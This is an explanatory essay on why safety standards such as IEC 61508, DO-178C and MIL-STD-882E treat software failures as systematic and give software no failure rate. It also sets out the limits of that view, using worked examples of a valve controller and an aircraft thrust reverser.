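# Why safety certification treats software as deterministic, and the limits of that assumption

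## Faults, failures and what a safety certificate claims

Safety certification is the process by which an authority decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service. Aircraft, medical devices, weapons and the shutdown systems of chemical plants all go through some form of it. Nearly all of these now contain software, which the standards guiding the decision treat as deterministic. On this view, a program does not wear out the way a pump does, and it fails only because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it. Assessors therefore look mainly at the development process and do not ask for a measured failure rate for the software.

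In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to certify an airliner and issues a type certificate for each design. Its guidance for aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ranks the ways a system can go wrong by their effect on the aeroplane and the people in it. The worst class is "catastrophic", which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. For this class, the applicant has to show that no single failure can cause the condition, and that the condition is not expected to occur during the whole working life of all aeroplanes of the type. The second requirement means a rate on the order of one occurrence in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), or fewer.

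Industrial plant has no single body of this kind. A company has to justify the safety of its systems, and its regulator checks the justification against published standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes one of the most influential, IEC 61508. According to IEC (2022), regulators treat international standards as the basis of "accepted good practice".

Regulators certify an aeroplane before it enters service, so their decision is a forecast. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long for any programme of test flights to confirm that forecast. For parts that break at a known rate, applicants calculate the probability of failure. For errors in requirements, design and implementation, they rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected those errors. The billion-hour figure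 applies only to hazards that the agency considers "statistically controllable". A certificate for a computer-controlled aeroplane therefore rests on a calculation about its hardware and a judgement about the care that went into its software.

### Fault and failure

A fault is a mistake in a specification, a design or a program, whether or not it has yet had any effect. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users require. A fault can remain in a product for twenty years without causing a failure. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call such a fault dormant. The original documents use these terms differently. Avizienis and colleagues also count physical causes as faults, while the FAA calls a design mistake an "error" and adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

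The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) describes a simple safety function in which a valve opens and lets water into a vessel when the temperature reaches a certain value. Suppose the value is 150 °C and the sensor reports whole degrees.

Nobody can predict the day a valve will stick from corrosion, and another valve from the same batch may last five years longer. But a maintenance department with records of a few thousand valves can estimate how many will stick in a year.

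Now suppose the valve is sound but the program contains a wrong comparison sign. The specification calls for the valve to open at 150 or above, and the programmer wrote "greater than 150". The valve correctly stays shut at 149 and opens at 151, but it also stays shut at exactly 150, and if the temperature settles there the vessel gets no water. A tester who tries 140 and 160 sees nothing wrong. The fault has been in the program since the programmer typed it, and it causes a failure every time the reading is 150.

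The corroded valve is a random hardware failure. Physical degradation causes such failures at unpredictable times, but at a rate that engineers can estimate. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes the randomness to the many degradation mechanisms that work at different speeds in different components, and to small manufacturing differences that make one part last longer than another under the same mechanism. The wrong sign produces a systematic failure, one tied in a definite way to a cause that only a change of design, process or documentation removes. Replacing the valve fixes the first problem, but reloading the program does not fix the second, because the new copy contains the same error.

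The two categories cover every failure by definition, because any failure of a safety system that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic. Systematic failures include those caused by a botched repair or a badly worded specification, as well as by a programming mistake. Not everyone finds the boundary clear. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*) thought the definition of a random hardware failure incomplete, and gave the example of a few stray photons flipping a bit in memory.

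### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Much of the confusion about software and certification comes from one word doing three jobs.

Most programmers take "deterministic" to mean *repeatable*, which is to say that a program gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. Internal state is whatever the program has stored from earlier inputs. The valve program is repeatable, and so is nearly any program that carries out one instruction after another, provided its inputs are defined carefully. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model has it depends on how its author defines inputs and behaviour. If the valve program also read a clock, the temperature alone would no longer determine its output, but the program would still be repeatable if the clock reading were counted as an input.

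The standards use "deterministic" in another sense, which applies only to failures. Electropedia's entry for *systematic failure* (2014), part of the official electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". This means the failure has a definite cause that someone can find and remove. Corrosion is also a cause, but in practice no one traces the chemistry of each valve, and replacing a corroded valve doesn't remove the cause, because the new one can corrode too.

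The remaining sense is *predictable*, meaning that people can work out beforehand, from the specification and the design, what the system will do. This is by far the strongest of the three senses, and it does not follow from the other two. Physicists have had the same argument about chaos. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* separates determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can observe, analyse and compute. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) also treats the two as distinct and denies that determinism implies predictability.

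A short program shows the gap. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The specification allows 100 steps for any starting number below 100, and a timer stops the program if it takes longer. The program finishes in 10 steps from 26 and 18 steps from 28, but it would need 111 steps from 27, so the timer stops it first.

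This program is repeatable, in that 27 fails every time. It fails because the step limit is too low for the rule, and an engineer can fix this by raising the limit. But a reader cannot tell from the text of the rule that 27 will fail and its neighbours will not, and the practical way to find out is to run the program.

Fewer than a hundred starting numbers can all be run quickly, but real control systems have far more states. Interference Technology's *What is Functional Safety?* claims that for some modern systems, such as those in self-driving cars, testing every digital state once, at a microsecond per test, would take longer than the age of the universe. The article adds that results from 99% of the states would tell us nothing about the other 1%. That is too strong as a claim about how often the system will fail, but it is right about any particular untested state, because one wrong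 sign can spoil a single reading and leave the readings on either side correct. The FAA advises that exhaustive testing may still suit simple systems but may be impossible or impractical for complex or highly integrated ones, for which applicants may rely on development assurance.

An assessor would like a program to be predictable, but the programmer can usually promise only that it is repeatable, meaning that the same inputs and starting state produce the same output. The number of possible cases makes the program's behaviour hard to predict, even though its inputs, unlike weather measurements, are exact.

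### Failure rates began with hardware

Engineers assigned failure rates to equipment before safety-critical software existed, and they developed the practice for hardware that breaks. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, begins its history with electronic tubes, which did the work of transistors during the Second World War and were the most failure-prone components in the equipment of the time. Military buyers wanted to know how reliable a set would be before anyone built it. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* calls the unreliable tube the catalyst for the new discipline, which statistics and mass production made possible. Statistics and mass production matter to the argument about software because a failure rate is meaningful only when there are many similar items whose lifetimes differ.

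The American military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 became the standard method for predicting how often electronic equipment fails. Its compilers collected failure data from the field and fitted a line to it. Later editions gave each type of component a constant failure rate, which engineers adjust with multipliers for factors such as temperature and quality. A constant rate means that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance that a part survives for t hours is e^(−λt). The December 1965 edition gave every monolithic integrated circuit the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. A box that contains 100 of these circuits and stops working if any one fails would have a failure rate of 40 per million hours, so it would run for 25,000 hours on average.

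Parts age, so the constant failure rate is a simplification. Engineers plot failure rate against age as a "bathtub curve". The rate is high at first, while defective parts fail, then stays level for a long time, and finally rises as the remaining parts wear out. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* assigns random hardware failures to the level period.

Hardware failure predictions are also open to doubt, so the contrast with software is not absolute. Peter and colleagues consider the handbook methods for making these predictions badly flawed. Extending the handbook's model of a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip gave a predicted time between failures of 13 seconds. They write that by the 1990s, how often systems failed depended on manufacturing, design and software interfaces, and no longer on component quality.

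Aviation's billion-hour target also began as an estimate rather than a measurement. The FAA traces it to the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a budget of one in ten million hours. It then assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them, which allowed each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in its 1982 circular.

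Through the 1980s companies increasingly put safety functions on programmable electronics, partly because of cost and partly because computers could do things that relays could not, such as check their own critical components while the plant ran. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia article, written while IEC 61508 was still a draft, even a simple safety function now ran on a system far more complicated than the hardwired circuit it replaced, and that system could fail in complex and not always predictable ways. Testing was necessary but not sufficient, and there was no widely accepted method for quantifying the probability of failure of complex systems containing software. The authorities relied instead on procedures for designing, writing and maintaining the software.

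The same article reports an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 60% of them, the cause had been "built in" before the system went into use. The sample is small, so the percentage is uncertain, but nobody could have predicted causes of this kind from a table of component lifetimes.

Standards followed slowly. Brazendale (1995) describes how the 1987 British guidelines on programmable electronic systems created demand for a general standard, which led to the IEC's draft. Easton (2024), in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*, writes that IEC 61508 was finished in 1998, after more than two decades of work prompted by incidents with computer control systems.

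### Levels, profiles, redundancy and learned components

IEC 61508 gives every safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, which sets how dependable the function must be. The level is higher when the plant relies more on the function for its safety. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the standard's numerical limits. A function that acts only occasionally, like the emergency valve, must fail dangerously on fewer than one demand in ten at SIL 1 and fewer than one in ten thousand at SIL 4. Engineers call the chance that a system fails the next time it is needed the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours.

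Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs) from A to E. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have, from catastrophic at A to no effect on safety at E, and it determines how rigorous the development must be. Unlike a SIL, a DAL has no associated failure rate.

A program's failure region is the set of inputs and internal states on which it fails. For the program with the wrong sign, that region is a single reading, 150 °C. How often the program fails depends on the operational profile, which is the range of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. In a plant that holds its vessel close to 150 °C every working day, the program will fail far more often than in one that runs at 90 °C all year and rarely reaches 150 °C, even though the program and the fault are identical.

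Redundancy means having more than one independent way to do the same job, such as a second valve on a second pipe. It works well against corrosion as long as the two valves don't corrode for a shared reason. If both valves came from the same bad batch of steel, or are controlled by the same faulty comparison, one cause can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

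A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. To build one that recognises runways in camera images, for example, engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and collect training data, in this case images labelled with the right answers. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs match most of those answers. Some systems could keep adjusting their parameters in service. Engineers call a component a frozen model if its parameters stay fixed after the authority approves it.

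## The argument that software fails only through design faults

The case for giving software no failure rate rests on six claims, each meant to support the ones after it:

1. Every copy of a program is identical.
2. A program does not wear out.
3. A program gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same.
4. Every software failure therefore comes from a fault that people put into the specification, the design or the code.
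5. Nobody can derive a failure rate for such faults from physics or from the record of earlier programs.
6. Confidence in software therefore has to come from preventing faults and from finding those that got in.

The claims about copies and wear are facts, and the claim about repeatable output is true of most programs. The claim that people introduce every fault is largely a convention, because it follows from how the standards classify failures. The claim about rates is an engineering judgement. The conclusion mixes judgement with policy, because a regulator could accept all of these claims and still ask for other kinds of evidence.

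### Identical copies that do not wear out

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list corrosion, fatigue, fungus and small manufacturing variations as things that designers of mechanical parts have to allow for and programmers do not. Valves from the same factory differ slightly, whereas copies of a program are identical, and an engineer can check this bit by bit.

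A valve's failure rate summarises how the lifetimes of many similar valves vary, but copies of a program do not vary in this way. All thousand copies with the wrong comparison sign fail at exactly 150 °C, and will still do so in thirty years. A tester learns nothing new about the program by running the same test on a second copy.

The memory chip that holds the program and the processor that runs it can both decay. Safety engineers count this decay as hardware failure, so the claims about copies and wear apply to the program as a set of instructions.

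Daniels and Tudor point out that complex chips can fail in very similar ways to software, because engineers write chip designs in languages that resemble programming languages. A note to clause 3.6.4 of IEC 61508's fourth part, reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, likewise classifies failures as "either random (in hardware) or systematic (in hardware or software)". Under this definition, a chip can fail in either way, but software can fail only systematically.

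The failure rate calculated for hardware also leaves out design faults. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) confirmed that IEC 61508 deliberately ignores the probability of systematic failure in both hardware and software. If a controller's circuit board has a design mistake, the failure rate that its maker calculates from component lifetimes does not include the failures that mistake causes.

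### Faults that people put in

A repeatable program that fails once will fail again whenever the same input and state recur. The failure therefore has a definite trigger, but this alone does not show that anyone made a mistake.

IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic by definition. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* derives this rule from two notes in the standard, without any data about software. No observation could therefore count against the rule. Even if nobody could explain a program's failure, an assessor would have to classify it as systematic.

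People can also disagree about where the fault lies. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed on Ariane 5, and one engineer might blame the code, another the requirements and a third the decision to reuse it. All three causes are human, so the disagreement does not weaken the argument. It matters more for preventing another loss, because checking code against its requirements will not expose a wrong requirement.

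Software sometimes fails because of code that was added deliberately, so "mistake" can be the wrong word for the cause. Daniels and Tudor mention the flight simulator that programmers hid in Microsoft Excel 97, which opened after a particular sequence of keystrokes and clicks. To a user who triggered it by accident, the spreadsheet would seem to have failed, though the code worked as its programmers intended. An attacker can hide a trigger in the same way. The claim that every failure comes from a fault holds for such cases only if "fault" includes deliberate additions that the user never asked for.

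### An unknown rate is still a rate

Hardware handbooks could give a failure rate for a type of circuit because the same type was used in thousands of devices and decayed in similar ways. A new program is usually a new design with its own faults, and it does not decay, so there is good reason to doubt that anyone can look up its failure rate in a table.

Faults follow some patterns across programs. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis by Hopkins and Hatton of a Fortran numerical library, in which typically 80% of the components had no known defect and the rest contained all the known defects. A tester who finds one fault in a component therefore has good reason to look for more there. But the number of faults doesn't determine how often a program fails. The valve program has one fault, and how often it fails depends on how often the vessel settles at 150 °C.

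Some engineers go further and conclude that, because all software failures are systematic, chance and statistics play no part in them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* calls this reasoning incorrect. A program responds to a given input the same way every time, but its inputs may arrive at random.

Suppose that over some years the vessel needs water 1,000 times, and that on two of those occasions the temperature settles at exactly 150 °C. The program fails on two demands in 1,000, so its pfd is about 0.002, which is within the limits for SIL 2. The pfd was the same before anyone noticed the wrong sign, but the plant's staff could not have predicted it because they did not know the fault existed. Once they know, they can calculate it from the temperature log in a few minutes, but they would rather correct the sign, and then the figure no longer applies.

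A program can have a failure rate even if nobody can predict it, just as a new alloy corrodes at some rate before any laboratory has measured it. Engineers dispute whether anyone can estimate the rate for software closely enough to rely on it, but that is a separate question from whether the rate exists.

### How the standards word it

The standards mostly make the weaker claim that nobody can predict the rate of systematic failures. According to a note to clause 3.6.5 of IEC 61508-4, engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures. Clause 3.6.6, on systematic failure, has the same "deterministic" wording as Electropedia. Neither clause rules out that a program in a particular plant fails with some frequency.

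Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C (2011), guidance from the American standards body RTCA. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A manufacturer therefore cannot take Level A to mean a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though that is the target for the catastrophic conditions that call for Level A.

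DO-178C also offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from measurements of the development work, such as how fast testers find defects. It explains that the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This wording covers only the methods available in 2011, so a better method could change the conclusion. Daniels and Tudor, who quote it, make the stronger claim that DO-178C rejects statistical techniques.

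The FAA circular on system safety, AC 25.1309-1B, recognises DO-178 as acceptable guidance. It does not count errors as failures, but its definition of a failure *condition* includes any dangerous condition caused by failures or errors. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to catastrophic failure conditions, so, read literally, it covers those caused by software errors.

The calculation that applicants submit leaves out developers' errors, which has the same effect on the result as giving software failure a probability of zero. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ on its own if experience indicates that the condition can occur. It also says that assigning probabilities to the errors of flight crews and maintenance staff is infeasible for now, but it gives no such reason for leaving out developers' errors.

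Medical devices follow the opposite convention. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail when deciding how strict its development had to be. The software's safety class therefore depended on the severity of the possible harm, though a hardware safeguard could lower the class by one step. The 2015 amendment kept the assumption, but manufacturers now take account of every safeguard outside the software and may assign the lowest class if those safeguards make the risk acceptable.

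If an infusion pump's software could deliver too much of a drug, its maker assumes that it will, and then asks how likely a separate flow limiter is to prevent the overdose. Aviation's calculation in effect sets the probability of software failure at 0 and the medical standard sets it at 1, without estimating it in either case.

Under the American defence standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), assessors should normally prefer representative data on how often a hazard occurs, if such data exist, to a verbal judgement. Section 4.4 treats software differently. It opens by stating that the assessment of risk for software "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. The section adds that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

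Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk named after the standard, describes what assessors do instead of estimating a probability. They rate how much control the software has over the hazard, on a five-step scale from full autonomy to no safety impact. This rating and the severity of the possible harm determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If the developers leave that work unfinished, the assessed risk rises to a level that the assessors take from a table. For the most critical software that level is "high", and the programme's manager has to put the risk forward for formal acceptance.

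The 2012 standard remains in force with one amendment. A standards catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, as the current version. In another talk titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link Change 1 to a Pentagon plan for reducing harm to civilians. They report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that any revision F still needed the group's recommendation and approval from the Pentagon's standardisation council.

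### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 has the most complicated position, because it defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under stated conditions and for a stated time (quoted in Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). Software safety integrity is the part that relates to dangerous systematic failures caused by software.

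A valve function at SIL 2 must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, and the software that carries it out takes on the same SIL. So does any other code that the developers cannot show to be separate from it, such as code in the same program that draws the operators' display.

IEC 61508 recommends methods for developing software, but does not require developers to show that their software stays within its share of the one-in-a-hundred limit. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an "apparent oddity". They argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement whether or not anyone checks it, and that developers should routinely show that the software meets it. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately.

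Software gets a "systematic capability" instead of a number, which Ladkin calls a "non-numerical quality". It grades how suitable a component is for a function of a given SIL. A SIL 3 function can use a component with systematic capability 3 but not one with capability 2. Developers can claim a higher grade if they have used more of the techniques that the standard lists.

The shared digit can cause confusion because SIL 3 comes with a numerical limit on dangerous failures, but developers who earn systematic capability 3 have not measured anything against that limit. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right". He would rely more on a program whose developers had used SPARK (a programming language designed for mathematical proof) thoroughly and translated it with well-checked tools than on one from a contractor whose work nobody had examined. But he objects to how assessors apply the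 idea. They record only whether a team used formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs, without asking how the team used them or for what.

The same standard also permits statistical evidence. According to Daniels and Tudor, its third part recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating the safety of SIL 4 software. A table in Annex D of the seventh part lists how much failure-free operation would support each SIL. At 95% confidence, a function that acts on demand needs 300 demands without failure for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. A function that works continuously needs three billion hours without failure for SIL 4. The annex is advisory and applies only to software that already exists.

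IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, but it also includes a table for inferring a program's failure rate from its record. These are consistent only if a program can have a failure rate that nobody can predict from its design.

### The case for refusing a number

Reliability engineers are used to having a reliability figure for every component, and some want one for software too. Daniels and Tudor remark that the usual reply, that the reliability is either 1 or 0, "does not tend to satisfy". The strongest practical reason for not giving a figure is that people who need one will use whatever figure they find.

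Suppose a team calculates that hardware contributes 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour to a catastrophic condition, and the form has a space for software. If they enter 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the design meets its target, but if they enter 10⁻⁷, it misses by a factor of a hundred. They have no evidence favouring either number, but they have an incentive to choose the first. If they have to leave the space blank, an assessor can at least see that the evidence for the software must come from somewhere else.

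Ladkin and Littlewood have anecdotal evidence of this temptation. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and declare their software good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the function in question. That is more than the number of hours they calculate would be needed, but the hours do not count as evidence. The calculation is valid only if the new use gives the system the same distribution of inputs as the old one, and they cannot see how anyone would show that in practice.

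Ladkin and Littlewood favour statistical evaluation of software under strict conditions, and Daniels and Tudor distrust it, but both pairs oppose inferring failure rates from software levels. Besides the pressure on individual assessors, Daniels and Tudor describe lobbying to let manufacturers use commercial and open-source software in safety-critical systems because of its service history, even if it wasn't developed to a safety standard. A rule against inferring failure rates from software levels doesn't settle whether service history should be enough, but it does prevent manufacturers from presenting a guessed failure rate as a measured one.

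Whether the argument justifies relying on careful development instead of testing depends on the reliability target. Almost nobody can collect three billion hours of failure-free running, so developers of SIL 4 or Level A software have little choice but to rely on careful development and checking. For a SIL 1 function, three hundred test demands is a modest programme. A regulator who accepts that every software failure comes from a design fault could still reasonably ask for those tests, under realistic conditions, as well as careful development.

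## How development requirements take the place of a failure rate

In civil aviation, careful software development means meeting a numbered list of objectives. The list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm.

In an invented example, a computer keeps an aeroplane's thrust reverser locked during flight. The reverser turns an engine's thrust forwards after landing to slow the aeroplane down. The requirement is that the computer unlocks the reverser only when the pilot has pulled the reverse lever and at least one of the two main landing-gear legs is compressed, which means it is carrying weight.

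### From a hazard to a list of objectives

The applicant starts with a functional hazard assessment early in the project, usually before anyone has written code. Engineers take each function in turn and ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. The FAA treats this as a matter of experienced judgement. The engineers need to know what the function does for the aeroplane, but not how the program will do it.

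The engineers would find at least two failure conditions for the reverser. If it stays locked on landing, the aeroplane needs more runway, which they might class as "major". If it unlocks in flight, the crew may lose control, which is catastrophic. The engineers can allow for anything that softens the effect, such as the crew having time to recognise the problem and act, but they also have to allow for anything that could make it worse, such as bad weather.

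The worst failure condition determines the level, so the reverser program gets Level A, even though on nearly every flight it only shortens the landing run. The numbers of DO-178C objectives at each level come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software. The probability limits below come from the FAA and apply to the failure condition as a whole, whatever its cause.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
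|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E | 0 |

Going from a minor to a major failure condition makes the allowed probability a hundred times smaller and adds 36 objectives, while going from hazardous to catastrophic reduces it by the same factor but adds only two. These counts leave out some of the extra work, because higher levels also require independent checking of more objectives. Even so, nobody could have derived the number of objectives from the probabilities.

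*Aviation Software*, a chapter by Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), explains why severity alone decides the level. It says that the consequences of a software failure can be identified but the risk cannot be expressed "in terms of likelihood", because the software fails consistently whenever the same inputs or conditions recur. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* calls it incorrect to conclude that a failure has no probability because it is repeatable. The DASA chapter also says that the levels are meant to limit the likelihood of development errors. DASA therefore does consider likelihood, but it applies the idea to developers' mistakes and puts no number on it.

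### Plans, traces and tests

DO-178C's objectives specify what developers must achieve but leave them some choice of method. The developers first write five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of every version of every item) and quality assurance. In the certification plan, they tell the authority what they intend to do and how they will prove that they did it. According to Rapita, the authority typically holds four audits, covering the plans, the development, the verification and finally the readiness for approval. The auditors see requirements, designs, reviews, test results and problem reports, but no failure rate for the program. Approval does not require the program to be free of known faults, since the FAA has a separate circular on managing problem reports that are still open.

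Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification. Rapita says that engineers new to DO-178C may be surprised at how little of the effort goes into writing code, particularly at Level A.

Much of the remaining work goes into traceability. Developers link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, and link those to the design, the code and the tests. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* stresses that the links have to work in both directions, so that a reviewer can find both requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for, like the flight simulator in Excel 97. But a requirement can be fully traced and still be wrong. Traceability can't show whether the computer should unlock the thrust reverser when one landing-gear leg is compressed or wait for both. That depends on how aircraft land, and conditions of this kind have led to runway accidents.

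Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Suppose a tester looked at the faulty valve program, saw "greater than 150", and wrote a test that expects the valve to stay shut at 150 °C. The program would pass. A tester working from the specification would expect the valve to open at 150 °C, and would find the fault if 150 were one of the values tried. It probably would be, because testers deliberately pick values at the edges of a range, where, as Daniels and Tudor point out, errors are more likely. Such tests are good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but poor at finding extra behaviour that no requirement mentions and failures on values nobody thought to try.

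For some objectives, DO-178C also requires independence, which means that a tool or someone other than the author checks the work. A second person may question an assumption the author never noticed making. The check is less useful if both people misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, which can easily happen if they trained together or have worked on the same products for years. If a tool replaces a step and nobody checks its output by hand, the developers must first show that the tool is dependable.

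### What structural coverage can and cannot detect

Developers use structural coverage analysis to record which parts of the code the tests exercise. Its main purpose is to judge the tests. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

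The reverser's decision has three conditions: left leg compressed, right leg compressed, and lever pulled. With three conditions there are eight possible combinations, and these four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Lever pulled | Should unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

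Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left leg, and the answer changes, so the left leg matters by itself. Tests 2 and 3 isolate the right leg in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the lever. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions can take as few as 11, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

Suppose the programmer wrote "both legs" where the requirement has "at least one leg". Test 1 exposes the mistake, because the reverser stays locked when it should unlock. The Level B measure is much easier to satisfy. One test with all three conditions true and one with all three false would make the decision come out both true and false, and the faulty program would pass both tests. A careful Level B team would write more tests, but coverage would be 100% with or without them.

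MC/DC also misses some faults because it measures coverage only of the code as written. If the programmer forgot the lever, the reverser would unlock whenever a leg was compressed. The decision in the code would then have only two conditions, so tests 1, 2 and 3 would achieve full MC/DC on it, and the faulty program would pass all three. Test 4 would catch the fault, but the coverage tool would not report that test as missing. Someone would have to read the requirement and notice that no test leaves the lever alone.

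Tests that satisfy all three measures can also miss a wrong value. The valve program's decision has a single condition, so the two tests at 140 °C and 160 °C satisfy all three measures but miss the program's fault.

When the analysis finds code that no test has reached, the developers must determine why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be dead, meaning that nothing can ever execute it. Level A also requires them to verify machine instructions that the compiler adds and that cannot be traced to the source code, an objective that Level B lacks. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, lists this among the "hidden objectives" of the previous edition, which the revision made explicit.

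IEC 61508 makes similar demands through tables in its third part, which grade each technique at each SIL from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". The tables recommend MC/DC at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommend it at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. Aviation developers have fewer techniques to choose from and more required results to produce. The IEC tables also include probabilistic testing, which none of DO-178C's 71 objectives requires.

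### A fault tree with and without software

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. If the event requires two independent failures together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either of two rare failures is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities.

Suppose the reverser has two control channels, each with its own sensors, processor and power supply, and unlocks only if both command it. In each channel, hardware failures cause a false "unlock" command at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both channels are working at the start of an hour, the chance that both go wrong during it is

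10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

That is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic condition.

The hardware figure assumes that a failed channel is detected soon, which an assessor would want to check. A channel stuck on "unlock" has no visible effect while the other keeps the reverser locked, so it could go unnoticed for weeks. The FAA calls this a latent failure and works through a similar case. If the remaining part fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that the first has already failed unnoticed must be no more than 10⁻⁴. A channel that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour reaches that limit in ten hours, so the design needs an automatic check at least every ten hours.

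Both channels run the same program. Suppose, purely for the sake of the arithmetic, that it contains a fault which makes both of them command "unlock" at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. This cause needs no second failure, so the engineer adds it:

10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁷.

The software contributes a thousand times as much as the hardware, and the total is a hundred times the limit. Parts ten times as reliable would cut the hardware term to 10⁻¹², and a third channel running the same program would cut it further, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, the software would have to fail in this way no more than about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, and no applicant can run a test long enough to demonstrate that.

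The applicant therefore leaves the software term out of the fault tree and develops the program to Level A. The FAA still expects the analysis to consider errors in requirements, design and implementation, and expects the developers to verify that the design limits the effects of faults. A strict reading of the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures could prohibit running the same program in both channels, because failures from a shared cause count as a single failure. Regulators disagree about how far Level A development resolves this problem.

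Leaving the software failure rate out of the calculation is sound only if Level A development keeps that rate below roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. None of the Level A objectives measures the rate, so the evidence has to come from the service record of software that met them.

### Thirty years of service

Airliner makers have used DO-178B, the previous edition, since 1992. Daniels and Tudor write that investigators have not attributed any accident that destroyed an aeroplane in passenger service, or damaged it beyond repair, to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements correctly. They put the world's fleet at 27,012 commercial jets and conclude that meeting the objectives "has been sufficient" for the software side of certification.

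The claim excludes cargo and military flying, accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and failures that a crew or backup system handled in time to save the aeroplane. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software has contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets. They cite a 2011 conference paper by Daniels for the claim, and their own paper appeared in 2022. Whether the record still stands depends on what investigators have found about accidents since then.

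Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, accept that the record of some critical systems is "extraordinarily impressive" and may show that those systems reached very high reliability. They object that Daniels and Tudor argue against statistical evidence for software but then rely on thirty years of experience, which is itself statistical evidence, and handle it loosely.

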